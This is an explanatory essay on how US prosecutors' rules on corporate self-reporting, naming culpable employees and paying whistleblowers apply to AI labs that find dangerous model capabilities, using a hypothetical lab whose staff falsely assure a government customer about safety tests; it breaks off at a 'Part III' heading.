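# Naming culpable employees, paying whistleblowers and corporate self-reporting: how US prosecutors' rules affect disclosure by AI labs

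## How federal prosecutors treat companies and why disclosure pays

Federal prosecutors in the United States can charge a company with a crime, but they often choose not to. Since 1999 the Department of Justice has given them general written guidance on how to decide. Over the years, the decision has come to depend more on whether the company reported the crime itself and helped identify the people who committed it. In August 2024 the Department also began offering money to individuals who report certain corporate crimes. The people best placed to do so are often the company's own employees, so a company and its staff may hold the same information, and each may have a reason to take it to prosecutors first.

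Prosecutors designed both offers with offences such as bribery and fraud in mind. Researchers at AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, may instead discover that a model has a dangerous capability. This means that it can carry out, or seriously help with, large-scale harm such as a cyberattack or the making of a weapon. Often nobody has committed a crime. Whether rules for exposing crimes also help to expose these dangers depends on the details of the rules, beginning with how a company becomes guilty of a crime.

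### When a company is guilty

A company acts only through people, so federal courts attribute to it what its people do, under a doctrine called respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"). According to the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, the chapter on corporate cases in its manual, the employee must have acted within the scope of their duties and intended, at least in part, to benefit the company.

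Both conditions are easy to meet. In a 1985 case, United States v. Automated Medical Laboratories, the company argued that an employee of its subsidiary had broken the law out of personal ambition. The appeals court upheld the company's conviction because the employee's advancement depended on the company doing well. The employee can be quite junior, and the company need not have made any money from the crime. A rule against the conduct is no defence either, since courts have held companies liable for acts that went against express instructions.

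Read literally, this makes a large company guilty whenever one of its thousands of employees commits a crime partly on its behalf. Prosecutors charge companies in far fewer cases than that. In *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, an earlier version of the same guidance, Thompson (2003) expected only a minority of cases to end in charges against the company itself. He was then deputy attorney general, the second-in-command at the Department of Justice. The Department now gives prosecutors eleven factors to weigh, including the seriousness of the offence, management's involvement, the company's record and the harm a prosecution would do to bystanders. It sets no presumption for or against charging. It also warns that a charge may be inappropriate where a company had a robust compliance programme (its internal system for preventing and detecting crime) and a single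 rogue employee committed the crime.

The eleven factors have no fixed weights, which gives prosecutors wide discretion. Garrett (2016), in *The Metamorphosis of Corporate Criminal Prosecutions*, described this discretion as "all things considered" and found that practice had drifted well away from the written guidelines. Most public companies settled without a conviction, although nothing in the guidelines called for that. Legal guilt is therefore often the easy question for a company's lawyers. They can still influence how prosecutors see the company, and early disclosure is one of the few ways to do that.

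### Five ways a case can end

From the mildest to the most severe, the outcomes are these:

- Declination: prosecutors decide not to charge the company, usually on condition that it gives up its profit from the offence. Akamai, an internet company, received one in June 2016 after promptly reporting misconduct under a pilot programme on foreign bribery.
- Non-prosecution agreement (NPA): a contract in which prosecutors file no charges while the company meets set terms. General Cable signed one in 2016. It had reported its own bribery, but the illegal payments ran through at least five countries over ten years, and senior executives had knowingly failed to put proper controls in place.
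- Deferred prosecution agreement (DPA): prosecutors file a charge in court, put the case on hold, and drop it if the company keeps its side of the bargain. General Motors obtained one after concealing defects that cost more than a hundred lives.
- Guilty plea: the company admits the crime and has a conviction on its record. It can expect a fine, and a government agency may bar it from public contracts.
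- Trial: the company contests the charge before a jury. This is rare, since companies under indictment almost always settle.

The third and fourth outcomes differ more than they seem to, and the usual example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Gerger's *Uncle Sam Wants You*, a defence lawyer's guide to company investigations, retells the story. Andersen's staff destroyed files on their client Enron, an energy company that was about to fail because of its accounting practices. Prosecutors indicted the whole firm for obstruction of justice in 2002 and won at trial. The Supreme Court later unanimously overturned the conviction because of a faulty jury instruction, but by then the firm had collapsed and thousands of employees who had nothing to do with Enron had lost their jobs.

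NPAs and DPAs exist largely to avoid that result. The Department of Justice treats them as a middle course for cases where a conviction would do serious harm to innocent people and a declination would let the company off too lightly. Their terms tend to be standard. According to a review of Garrett's book *Too Big to Jail* in The New York Review of Books, most deferred prosecutions included a fine, ethics training for employees, and a new or better compliance programme, usually described in general terms.

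### Reporting a crime and helping to investigate it

A company can earn leniency by two acts, which prosecutors assess separately. The first is self-disclosure, a company's voluntary report of its own suspected crime before prosecutors learn of it. The Department of Justice counts a report as voluntary only if the company made it promptly, had no prior duty to make it (under a statute, regulation or contract, for example), and came forward before there was an imminent threat of exposure or a government investigation.

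Cooperation can begin after investigators have arrived. A company cooperates by handing over documents, making employees available for interviews and sharing the findings of its own inquiry. It starts with no credit and earns it step by step. It may keep its communications with its lawyers confidential, but it has to disclose the underlying facts.

A company may report a crime and then be slow to cooperate, or say nothing, get caught and then cooperate fully. Embraer, the Brazilian aircraft maker, had not reported its foreign bribery but cooperated fully with the investigation. In 2016 it received a penalty 20 per cent below the bottom of the range in the federal sentencing guidelines. General Cable, which had reported its own misconduct, received a 50 per cent reduction the same year. *The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the Department's policies, gives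 both figures. The comparison is rough because Embraer had also fallen short in putting things right afterwards.

Prosecutors reward companies for disclosure because they would otherwise miss many of these crimes, and because a company's structure makes it hard to tell who did what. Several departments may share responsibility for a decision, the records may be in different countries, and the people who knew may have left. Prosecutors say their target is the individuals responsible. When the Department of Justice published its first department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy (CEP) on 10 March 2026, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the policy gives companies a reason to come forward so that prosecutors can hold individual wrongdoers accountable.

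The Department cannot order a company to confess, so it has to offer an incentive. Prosecutors can subpoena records and testimony, but only once they know there is something to look for. And a company has respectable reasons to keep quiet. Andrews and colleagues, who advise companies on this decision, name several: the government might never find out, an investigation has no fixed length or cost, and prosecutors publish the outcome even when they decline to prosecute. A company can instead investigate quietly, fix the problem and wait to see whether investigators contact it. If they do, it can still earn substantial credit by cooperating.

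### How leniency grew, and the complaint after 2008

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division has run a leniency programme since 1978, but general guidance on charging companies dates from June 1999, when Deputy Attorney General Eric Holder circulated the department's *Bringing Criminal Charges Against Corporations* (1999). Holder listed eight factors and left prosecutors free to disregard them. Disclosure and cooperation shared a single factor. In judging cooperation, prosecutors could consider whether a company would identify the culprits, including senior executives, and waive the confidentiality of its dealings with its lawyers. They could also penalise a company for paying the legal fees of culpable employees. Lawyers and others protested that prosecutors were using the guidance to extract waivers. Filip gave way on both waivers and legal fees in the August 2008 revision, *Principles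 of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations* (2008): credit would depend on the facts a company disclosed, and prosecutors were to ignore legal fees. Filip's nine factors, unlike Holder's eight, bound every federal prosecutor. Identifying the people involved still counted in a company's favour but was not a strict condition. According to Gerger, a company could often earn at least some credit with a presentation to the effect that "mistakes were made".

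Less than three weeks after Filip signed the revision, the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. Banks later paid very large penalties over the financial crisis. The federal judge Rakoff (2014) pointed out in *Why Have No High-Level Executives Been Prosecuted?* that, by late 2013, prosecutors had not convicted any high-level executive in connection with the crisis. They had successfully prosecuted more than 800 people after the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s.

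Rakoff partly blamed prosecutors' habit of settling with companies. A prosecutor pursuing individuals starts with a junior participant, offers a lighter sentence in return for evidence, and works upwards over months or years. When the target is the company, the prosecutor invites in its lawyers, who propose an internal investigation and ask the government to wait for the results. Six months later they return with a detailed report and a promise to do better. The two sides sign a DPA, which in effect ends the case, and the executives who committed the misconduct are not prosecuted.

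Garrett's figures suggest the pattern extended beyond banks. Prosecutors signed 306 DPAs and NPAs with companies between 2001 and 2014, but prosecuted individuals in only 104 of those cases, about a third. Most of the 414 people they prosecuted were middle managers or below, and more than 40 per cent received no jail time.

Settlements were probably only part of the cause. Rakoff took no position on whether any given executive had committed fraud. He also gave weight to simpler explanations. The FBI had moved agents to counter-terrorism after 2001, and by about 2007 it had 120 agents to review more than 50,000 reports of mortgage fraud. Other critics, including Columbia law professor John Coffee in HuffPost, traced the reluctance to charge to Holder's 1999 memo, which allowed prosecutors to consider the collateral damage of a prosecution.

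Federal prosecutors can convict a company without proving that a manager committed the crime. They can rely on a junior employee's crime, or leave open which of several executives gave the order, so a sound case against a company may include no sound case against anyone senior. This weakens one of Rakoff's arguments. He reasoned that prosecutors must prove a manager's guilt to convict a company, and asked why they don't then indict the manager. Garrett drew a different conclusion from the same record, arguing in *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* that more cases against individuals would not be an adequate substitute for prosecuting companies.

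In response, Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates announced in September 2015 that companies must hand over all relevant facts about the individuals involved in the misconduct to receive any cooperation credit, according to the Department of Justice's *Individual Accountability* page.

### Who wants what

Under that condition, at least three parties have different interests when a crime is suspected. The company wants the mildest outcome it can get. Depending on how likely discovery is, its best course may be to stay silent or to report quickly and name its own employees. The managers who make that decision may be among the people the company would have to name.

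An employee who took part in the crime faces prison even if the company settles, because the Department of Justice does not let a deal with a company shield individuals, except in extraordinary circumstances. The employer may also become the main source of evidence against them. Gerger points out that a company can tell its staff to answer its lawyers' questions or lose their jobs, and can then give the answers to the government, which cannot make that threat itself.

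An employee who merely learns of a colleague's crime has generally committed none. People in charge are at greater risk, because prosecutors can ask a jury to infer guilty intent from a deliberate failure to look. An employee who knows of a crime can keep quiet, report it internally or go to prosecutors, who since 2024 may pay for the information. If prosecutors hear from the employee first, the company may have lost its chance to disclose voluntarily.

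Suppose a researcher at an AI lab is testing a model a few weeks before its release and finds that, with some persistence, a person with no laboratory training can get it to guide them through making a dangerous virus. The researcher isn't certain that a second test would give the same result, and the manager wants to keep to the release date. So far nobody has lied or broken any law that prosecutors would recognise. But if someone at the lab then assures a government customer that the model has passed its safety tests, knowing this is false, the finding may become evidence of fraud. The company, a participant in the fraud and a witness to it would each have different things to lose. The researcher and the lab each have to decide whom to tell.

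## The requirement to name the employees involved

Suppose the lab in that example decides to tell prosecutors that it misled a government customer with a false assurance. To earn credit for cooperating, it must also give them the facts about who wrote the assurance, who approved it and who knew it was false. This naming requirement obliges a company seeking credit to give prosecutors all relevant non-privileged facts about the individuals involved. (Privileged material is, roughly, confidential communication between a client and a lawyer.) The Department of Justice adopted the requirement in its strict form in 2015 and has revised it several times since, mostly changing which people a company must name and how quickly.

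### The Yates memo

Yates (2015), in *Individual Accountability for Corporate Wrongdoing*, gave prosecutors and the Department's civil lawyers six instructions:

1. Give a company no cooperation credit unless it provides all relevant facts about the individuals responsible for the misconduct.
2. Focus on individuals from the start of every investigation.
3. Keep criminal and civil lawyers in routine contact.
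4. Do not protect individuals from liability in a settlement with their company, except in extraordinary circumstances or under an approved policy such as antitrust leniency.
5. Do not settle with a company without a clear plan for the related cases against individuals, and record the reasons for any decision not to pursue them.
6. In civil cases, do not let a person's inability to pay settle whether to sue.

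Only the first sets a condition for companies. To be eligible for credit, a company had to identify everyone involved in or responsible for the misconduct, "regardless of their position, status or seniority". A company that declined to find out who they were was also ineligible, so its lawyers could not protect an executive by not asking questions. How much credit an eligible company received still depended on older criteria, such as the speed and thoroughness of its investigation.

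If prosecutors would still need a company's help with individuals after a settlement, Yates told them to require in the agreement that the company keep providing information, with specific consequences if it failed to do so. The same threshold applied in civil cases, including those under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government.

Prosecutors had long wanted companies to identify the employees involved, and Filip's 2008 guidance already counted doing so in a company's favour. Yates acknowledged this in a speech that November (*Deputy Attorney General Sally Quillian Yates Delivers Remarks at American Banking Association*). Cooperation credit had previously been "a sliding scale of sorts", on which a company could earn something even if it held back facts about individuals. Under the memo, a company had to provide those facts before prosecutors would consider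 any credit. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2016) found much of the memo strikingly similar to earlier guidance, but listed the duty to identify individuals among the significant changes for companies running internal investigations.

Companies worried that they would have to investigate everything and everyone. Yates answered that the Department did not want a years-long, multimillion-dollar inquiry each time a company learned of misconduct. A company should match the investigation to the scale of the wrongdoing and call the prosecutor if it was unsure. It did not need all the facts on the first day, as long as it handed them over as it found them. But prosecutors would presume that a company had access to its own evidence, and a company that lacked access or could not legally share the material had to tell them.

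Some lawyers predicted that fewer companies would cooperate on these terms. Yates doubted it, because she thought a board would struggle to explain to shareholders why it had given up substantial leniency just to avoid disclosing what individuals had done. If fewer companies did cooperate and the number of settlements fell, she said, "we're okay with that". The Department added the new condition to its manual the same day. It also made disclosure and cooperation separate factors, after treating them as one since Holder's 1999 memo.

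The other five instructions bind the government's lawyers, but they also affect employees. Yates expected that if prosecutors focused on individuals early, employees who knew about the misconduct would be more likely to give evidence against people above them. Rakoff complained that prosecutors had abandoned a similar method. The fourth instruction also took away personal immunity at the company's expense, which executives might have wanted from a settlement.

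### Who counts as involved

In November 2018 Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein narrowed the condition. In criminal cases, a company now had to identify only the people who were "substantially involved in or responsible for" the crime. Rosenstein argued that investigations should not stall while a company gathered information about people with minor roles whom prosecutors were unlikely to charge. In civil cases he went further, letting government lawyers give partial credit to a company that disclosed wrongdoing by its senior officials without identifying everyone else involved.

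This reduced the work companies had to do but left more to their judgement. If a sales assistant at the lab had sent the false assurance on a manager's instructions, half suspecting that something was wrong, the lab could have judged the assistant's part insubstantial and left the name out. It could have made the same judgement about a vice-president who was copied into the emails and never replied.

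Lisa Monaco, who became deputy attorney general in April 2021, withdrew the change in a memo that October. She thought the distinction had proved confusing and left too much to the company's judgement. People on the edge of a scheme may also be good witnesses. Hedge Fund Law Report's *Deputy AG Announces Changes to DOJ Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policies* lists the renewed duty to identify culpable individuals as one of the memo's three main subjects, along with a company's past misconduct and the use of outside monitors. Companies again had to provide the facts about everyone involved, which would include both the assistant and the silent vice-president.

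### Names by a deadline

A company could still meet that condition slowly, for example by investigating for a year and then giving prosecutors the names in one finished report. By then, witnesses might have forgotten details or the deadline for bringing charges might have passed. *Further Revisions to Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policies* (Monaco, 2022) therefore required companies seeking full credit to deliver the facts and evidence about individuals early enough for prosecutors to investigate those people and seek charges. A company that found something significant and delayed disclosing it risked losing its eligibility for credit.

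In every corporate settlement, prosecutors had to assess whether the company had provided evidence promptly, and reduce or withhold credit if they found undue or intentional delay. They would often specify which evidence they wanted first. If they did not, the company was to assume that they most wanted information on individuals, including messages those people had sent or received during the misconduct. This conflicted with the process Rakoff had described, in which prosecutors waited months for the company's lawyers to return with a full report.

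Monaco also required prosecutors to try to finish investigating individuals, and bring any charges, before or at the same time as they settled with the company. Yates had asked for a plan to resolve the individual cases, but under Monaco's memo, a prosecutor who wanted to settle first needed a supervisor to approve both the settlement and a written account of every potentially culpable person, the remaining work and how to finish it before the statute of limitations expired.

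The memo gave companies some housekeeping as well:

- Pay: prosecutors would ask whether a company could take back pay from people who contributed to a crime (a "clawback"), and whether it had actually tried.
- Messages: they would ask whether the company could retrieve work-related texts and chats from employees' own phones.
- Secrecy: they would ask whether the company had used non-disclosure or non-disparagement clauses to keep criminal misconduct from becoming public.

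None of these was a condition of credit in the way that naming employees was. Prosecutors considered pay and secrecy when they judged a company's compliance programme, and its handling of phones could also affect how they judged its cooperation. Clawbacks still exposed employees to a new risk, because an employer might now give prosecutors the facts about someone and then demand last year's bonus back. In March 2023 the Criminal Division added a direct incentive for clawbacks, a three-year pilot that let a company deduct recovered pay from its fine.

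### The rules since 2025

The Criminal Division revised its own enforcement policy in May 2025. Its head, Matthew Galeotti, told prosecutors that their first priority was to prosecute individual criminals and that not all corporate misconduct called for a criminal case against the company. The main change for companies was a surer route to a declination, while the duty to name people stayed much as it was. The division already expected a fully cooperating company to disclose what its officers, employees and agents had done, and to attribute facts to specific sources where privilege allowed. According to Gerger, companies once earned some credit for a presentation to the effect that "mistakes were made", but such a presentation would meet neither expectation.

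According to Mondaq's *DOJ leaders affirm new approach to corporate criminal enforcement*, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche then said that prosecutors should seek a corporate resolution only when they could identify at least one culpable individual whose conduct they could fairly attribute to the company. The law does not require prosecutors to identify such a person to convict a company.

Blanche's instruction may give companies a reason not to name employees. If prosecutors need a culpable person before they will pursue the company, a company that names one may supply the missing part of the case against itself, while one that stays silent and whose records are muddled might never give them enough to proceed. The leniency on offer is meant to counter this, and the next section sets out how much of it a company can count on.

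The department-wide CEP of March 2026 combined different offices' policies. Robins Kaplan, a law firm, describes it as a single framework for the Department's criminal cases, with antitrust as the main exception, and says prosecutors want "names, facts, and proof, not abstract corporate fault". A company that had dealt only with a local US attorney's office, for example, now has to measure its disclosures against the common policy and can no longer look for an office with easier terms.

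The Department's new National Fraud Enforcement Division issued the latest document, Directive 26-12 on corporate cases, on 1 October 2026. The White House had announced the division in January and established it in April. Its head, Colin McDonald, set out its mission and priorities in an August memo, which Sidley's *DOJ’s National Fraud Enforcement Division Issues Inaugural Memorandum* describes. According to Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities*, prosecutors considering charges must now give "great weight" to a list of factors that includes fraud on government programmes and threats to national security. A lab that sells to federal agencies could easily meet the first of these, and perhaps the second.

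The directive seems to change little about cooperation. MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations* reports that the division's prosecutors should follow the Department's broader corporate policies, so the naming requirement applies to them through the CEP. The directive may make a practical difference to a company after it settles. Appel (2026) reported in *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* that a Corporate Enforcement Section will check that companies keep to the terms of their criminal resolutions. Those terms can include a duty to keep supplying facts about individuals. McDonald also promised a whistleblower programme, and on 20 October the Justice Department (2026) launched it as WHIP, which pays employees and others for tips that lead to charges.

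### Inside an internal investigation

All these rules depend on the company being able to find out who did what. Usually it hires an outside law firm, which secures emails and other records and then interviews staff. At the lab, the lawyers would want to interview the researcher who tested the model, the manager who received the results and the salesperson who dealt with the customer. They would probably begin each interview with the same short speech.

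When a company's lawyers interview an employee, they give an Upjohn warning, named after a 1981 Supreme Court case. The drug company Upjohn suspected that it had made improper payments to foreign officials, and its general counsel sent questionnaires to managers and interviewed staff. The tax authorities demanded the answers, but the Court held that attorney-client privilege protected what employees at any level had told the company's lawyers so that the company could get legal advice. Because the privilege belongs to the company, the lawyer warns the employee that the lawyer represents only the company, that the conversation is confidential, and that the company alone can decide to give up that confidentiality and tell the government what the employee said.

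Employees can easily accept the warning that the lawyer represents the company without thinking about what it means. The lawyer is polite, seems to be on the employee's side, and may have helped the employee with other matters. In a case that reached a federal appeals court in 2009, Broadcom's former finance chief, William Ruehle, tried to keep prosecutors from using what he had told the company's lawyers, who were also defending him in related lawsuits. The lawyers said they had warned him, but they had no written record, and the trial judge did not believe them. Ruehle still lost on appeal because he had known that the company would pass the information to its outside auditors, and so had not spoken in confidence.

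An employee who may have something to hide, or might appear to, needs a separate lawyer, because one lawyer can't properly advise the company to disclose the facts about a person and also advise that person whether to talk. Companies often pay for the second lawyer. Prosecutors once discouraged this. In 2008 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of charges against 13 people, most of them former partners and employees of the accounting firm KPMG, because the government had pressed the firm to cut off their legal fees. But companies don't have to arrange a lawyer for everyone before the first interview, and a junior employee may not realise they need one until afterwards.

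Yates described the limit of privilege: "legal advice is privileged. Facts are not." In the lab's case, the lawyers' notes of their conversation with the salesperson may be protected at least in part, and the lab can withhold them without losing credit. But if the salesperson told the lawyers that the manager had dictated the assurance, the lab must still give prosecutors that fact, unless it has already provided the same information in another form.

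The distinction between a lawyer's notes and the facts in them is harder to maintain when the lawyer reports to prosecutors. Many lawyers summarize each witness's interview orally and keep the written notes, but this can forfeit the notes' legal protection. In 2017 a federal magistrate judge in Florida ruled that General Cable's law firm had lost the protection for its interview notes by reading out their substance to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Former executives whom the Commission was suing could then demand the same material. A company that gives prosecutors detailed accounts of named employees may therefore give those employees material to use in their own defense.

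A different problem arises if prosecutors steer the interviews. The Constitution bars the government from forcing people to incriminate themselves, and threatening to fire them can count as force. A private employer may make that threat as long as it is not acting for the government. In United States v. Connolly, the authorities had prompted Deutsche Bank to investigate the rigging of Libor, a benchmark interest rate. The bank's lawyers interviewed Gavin Black, a London trader, who had to answer or lose his job. In 2019 Judge Colleen McMahon found that the government had in effect outsourced its investigation to the bank. The government had done little investigating of its own, and had told the bank's lawyers whom to interview and even how to approach Black. She treated his statements as compelled by the government.

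McMahon accepted Black's argument but granted him no relief, because she also found that prosecutors had not used the statements against him. In 2022 an appeals court threw out the convictions of Black and Matthew Connolly, a New York trader, because the evidence did not prove that the bank's rate submissions were false. The court therefore did not need to rule on the interviews, which leaves McMahon's finding as more of a warning than a binding rule.

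The naming requirement encourages companies to act in the way that troubled her. Yates advised companies unsure how broadly to investigate to ask the prosecutor, and under Monaco's memo prosecutors often specify the evidence they want first. Both are sensible ways to save time, but if prosecutors and the company go on to discuss whom to interview next and what to ask, the company's lawyers may become agents of the government. As a safeguard, Yates told prosecutors in her original memo to investigate individuals themselves before, during and after the company's cooperation, and not to wait for the company's results.

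### Whether employees stop talking

The law professor Beale (2020) observed that most commentary on the Yates memo was practical, focusing on what problems the memo might cause and whether it would deter misconduct or change corporate culture. One early fear was that employees would refuse to talk to their own company's lawyers, so both the company and prosecutors would learn less.

Yates acknowledged that the policy would make some employees nervous and said some had reason to be. But she said the tension between company and employee was "nothing new" and was already reflected in the standard warning that company lawyers give employees. She also said a company had to report the facts about the people involved but did not have to call any of them culpable.

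She was right about the law, since companies could always pass on what employees told them, but the threshold made them more likely to do so. Before 2015 a company could hold back some facts about a valued colleague and still earn partial credit, so an employee who confided in the company's lawyers had some hope of protection. The threshold left companies little room to offer it. For anyone who did commit a crime, losing a job is usually better than giving prosecutors a confession, so the people who know most have the best reason not to talk to the company's lawyers.

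It is hard to measure how often employees decline interviews, because companies don't publish the number. The loss of evidence may be smaller than critics feared. Investigators can get emails and payment records without a witness's cooperation, innocent colleagues usually have no reason to stay silent, and prosecutors can offer reluctant witnesses leniency that employers can't. Staff may also start writing less down, which would matter a good deal in a research lab.

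### Whether companies blame junior staff

A second worry is that the company decides what to investigate and how to present the findings. Its managers hire the investigators, or at least know the people who do. If someone has to take the blame, the company loses less by naming a regional sales manager than by naming the chief executive. The government gets a conviction that looks like accountability, and the company still gets credit for cooperating.

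Yates had anticipated this, which is partly why she insisted that companies name everyone involved, whatever their rank. She also told prosecutors to compare a company's account with their own findings so that it did not "minimize the behavior or role of any individual". In her November speech she added that she expected internal investigations to be appropriately independent. A board can have directors from outside management supervise the lawyers, which helps when the suspects include the people who would otherwise instruct them.

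These safeguards work better against a missing name than against a slanted account. Even a company that discloses everything it knows may have little evidence about its chief executive, because senior people tend to approve things in meetings and leave the emails to others. Yates noted that top executives may be insulated from the daily activity in which misconduct occurs, which makes it hard to prove what they knew. So a company can comply honestly and still give prosecutors evidence mostly against junior staff. At the lab, the salesperson's message to the customer is in writing, but the manager's remark that the test result "probably won't replicate" may exist only in the researcher's memory.

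Garrett found that prosecutors mostly charged middle managers and people below them. Companies may have steered prosecutors towards these employees, but middle managers may also have committed most of the crimes or been easier to convict. His figures end in 2014, when a company could still earn credit while withholding information about individuals, so they predate Yates's attempt to fix the problem and can't show whether it worked.

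Checking a company's account requires prosecutors and agents with time to investigate it themselves, and the FBI's shortage of agents for mortgage fraud suggests how easily the government can lack them. An employee who goes directly to prosecutors provides another check because the company does not control what that person says. This may be the best argument for paying whistleblowers as a response to the scapegoating objection.

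### Whether prosecutors charge more individuals

Garrett, whose count is the best from before the Yates memo, found that about a third of corporate settlements came with a prosecution of at least one individual. If the memo worked as intended, that share should have risen after 2015.

That is hard to test. Deutsche Bank settled the Libor case in April 2015, and prosecutors charged Black and Connolly the following year. A count of charges made at the time of the settlement would have missed them. Someone counting later might credit the Yates memo, which came out between the two dates, even though the investigation had been running for years. Both convictions were later overturned, so a count of charges would also overstate what prosecutors achieved.

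The mix of cases also shifts. A fair comparison would match agreements before and after September 2015 by type of crime and company size, follow each for several years, and allow for Rosenstein's narrower rule between 2018 and 2021. It would also have to include companies that received declinations, because the memo could have changed which companies settled.

Broader figures show no surge in prosecutions. TRAC, a research centre founded at Syracuse University that collects federal court and prosecution records, found that federal white-collar prosecutions roughly halved between 2011 and 2021, a decline that began before the memo and continued after it. However, most of those defendants had nothing to do with a corporate settlement, and prosecutions might have fallen further without the memo.

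The most recent count comes from the Criminal Division's Fraud Section, which handles many of the largest corporate cases. In 2025 it charged more than 250 individuals and brought 15 corporate enforcement actions, according to Mondaq's *DOJ highlights 2025 fraud enforcement activity*. The totals can't be used to calculate how many employees were charged per corporate case, because they don't show how many of the individuals worked for one of the 15 companies. Much of the section's work is health-care fraud, where the defendant is often a doctor or clinic owner and no large company is involved.

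Fifteen was more than the section's total for 2024, and it included three corporate indictments, of the voting-technology company Smartmatic, the telehealth company Done Global and a related business, Mindful Mental Wellness. Tonolli, a defence lawyer, points out that the section had not indicted a company in the previous 15 years. Executives of Smartmatic and Done Global had faced charges since 2024, so in both cases prosecutors charged individuals before the company, much as Yates had wanted. But the companies contested the indictments, so the cases are poor evidence about companies that name their staff in return for leniency.

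## What a company gains by reporting first

A company that reports its own crime under the March 2026 CEP can avoid prosecution, but it must give up its profit from the offence and compensate any victims. If it waits for investigators to find the crime, prosecutors can still bring charges, and under the policy cooperating can reduce the fine by at most half.

The offer has become firmer over ten years. Under the 2016 bribery pilot, which gave Akamai its declination, a company that met the conditions was only eligible for one. By January 2023 the Criminal Division was offering a presumption of declination, and not just in bribery cases. But a company with a criminal record or another aggravating factor had to report "immediately" and cooperate to an "extraordinary" degree, and as Andrews and colleagues point out, the policy defined neither word. In May 2025 the division replaced the presumption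 with a commitment that it "will decline to prosecute" a company that meets the conditions. The department-wide policy of 2026 makes the same commitment, and WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) found that the new policy repeats the 2025 text almost word for word.

### Part I: no prosecution

To qualify under Part I, a company must have disclosed the misconduct voluntarily, cooperated fully and remedied it in good time, and there must be no aggravating circumstances.

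The Department of Justice's 2025 *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* sets out what full cooperation involves. Besides meeting the naming requirement, a company must update prosecutors during its own investigation and tell them about useful evidence it doesn't hold. It must produce documents kept abroad or show which foreign law prevents it. Where possible, it must also make current and former employees available for interview.

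Prosecutors may ask the company to postpone an interview so that its investigation and theirs don't interfere with each other. The policy says that they will request only a limited delay and will not "affirmatively direct" the company's investigation. Judge McMahon found that prosecutors had more or less directed Deutsche Bank's.

To put matters right, a company has to work out why the misconduct happened, fix its compliance programme, control how staff use apps that automatically delete messages, and discipline the people responsible. Discipline can extend to their supervisors. At the lab that misled a government customer, the manager who dictated the false assurance and an executive who should have caught it could both expect to be disciplined.

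### What makes a report voluntary

National Law Review's *The DOJ’s New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) quotes the definition of voluntary self-disclosure from the 2026 policy. It has five elements:

1. The company discloses the misconduct in good faith to the appropriate part of the Department.
2. The Department does not already know about it.
3. The company had no existing obligation to disclose it to the Department.
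4. The company comes forward before there is an imminent threat of disclosure or of a government investigation.
5. It does so reasonably promptly after becoming aware of the misconduct, and it has to prove that it was prompt.

A company can fail the second test without knowing it. AAR, an aviation services company, reported foreign bribery before it was aware of any government interest. But a source had already alerted the Department, and foreign media had reported irregularities, so prosecutors did not treat the report as voluntary. AAR settled in December 2024 with 45 per cent off its penalty. An exception to this test covers some cases in which an employee has reported both internally and to prosecutors, and it gives the company at most 120 days to report.

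The policy sets no general deadline for a prompt report. Andrew Gentin, then a senior official in the Fraud Section, said in 2023 that prosecutors had accepted most disclosures made within about six months. Prosecutors decided that the chemical company Albemarle had reported too late, about nine months after it obtained evidence of misconduct, though it also received a 45 per cent reduction in its fine. The Department encourages companies to come forward before they finish investigating. The lab could therefore report that the assurance was false before it knew whether anyone had intended to deceive.

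The third element could cause the lab more trouble. Federal procurement rules require many government contractors to disclose credible evidence of fraud connected with a contract. The law firm Bradley (2026) asks how that duty fits with a policy that rewards only voluntary reports. Contractors must tell the agency's inspector general and contracting officer, while the CEP refers to a duty to tell the Department of Justice. On that wording, the lab could still make a voluntary report to prosecutors. Relying on this would be unwise, because the Department's general principles treat a duty under a regulation or contract as a reason to deny credit. Laws that require AI developers to report safety incidents could raise the same question.

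Law firms disagree about whether a company that reports misconduct only to a regulator can qualify for credit under the Justice Department's policy. Kelley Drye's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) says such a report will not suffice. Beveridge & Diamond's *Department of Justice Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Criminal Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure* says some of these reports can qualify. A footnote to the policy, which WilmerHale reproduces, answers the question. Reports made only to federal regulators, state or local governments, or civil enforcement agencies "generally do not qualify", but a good-faith report to one of them may qualify "if appropriate under the circumstances", at the Department's discretion.

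Kelley Drye therefore treated a general rule as absolute, and Beveridge & Diamond are right that an exception exists. The exception is a real change for some companies, because the Department's environmental prosecutors previously refused to accept reports made only to a regulator. But no company can know in advance that prosecutors will apply it. If the lab told only its customer's inspector general, it would be relying on prosecutors' discretion, when it could have removed most of the doubt by also reporting to prosecutors the same day.

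### Part II: near misses

Part II covers a company that cooperated fully and put matters right but does not qualify for a declination, either because its good-faith report did not meet the definition of voluntary or because aggravating factors call for a criminal resolution. The company receives an NPA lasting less than three years, unless those factors are particularly egregious or there are several of them. Prosecutors will not impose an outside monitor, and they take between 50 and 75 per cent off the low end of the federal Sentencing Guidelines range. The 2025 policy set the reduction at 75 per cent.

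Part II is narrower than the Department of Justice's own summary suggests. The Department's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, a web page updated in July 2026, says these terms are available to any company that cooperated and remediated but can't have a declination. According to Paul Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, the policy itself requires the company to be ineligible for a declination "solely because" of one of the two reasons. A company that never reported therefore doesn't qualify, however well it cooperated later.

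Extreme Networks signed the first near-miss agreement on these terms in October 2026. It had sold networking equipment and services to a Russian weapons manufacturer, in breach of sanctions and export controls. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First "Near-Miss" Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) explains that the company did not get a declination because it came forward expecting imminent press coverage. It paid a fine of about $488,000 and forfeited the same amount. Prosecutors gave it credit for investigating in good faith before the press became interested.

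### Part III: everyone else

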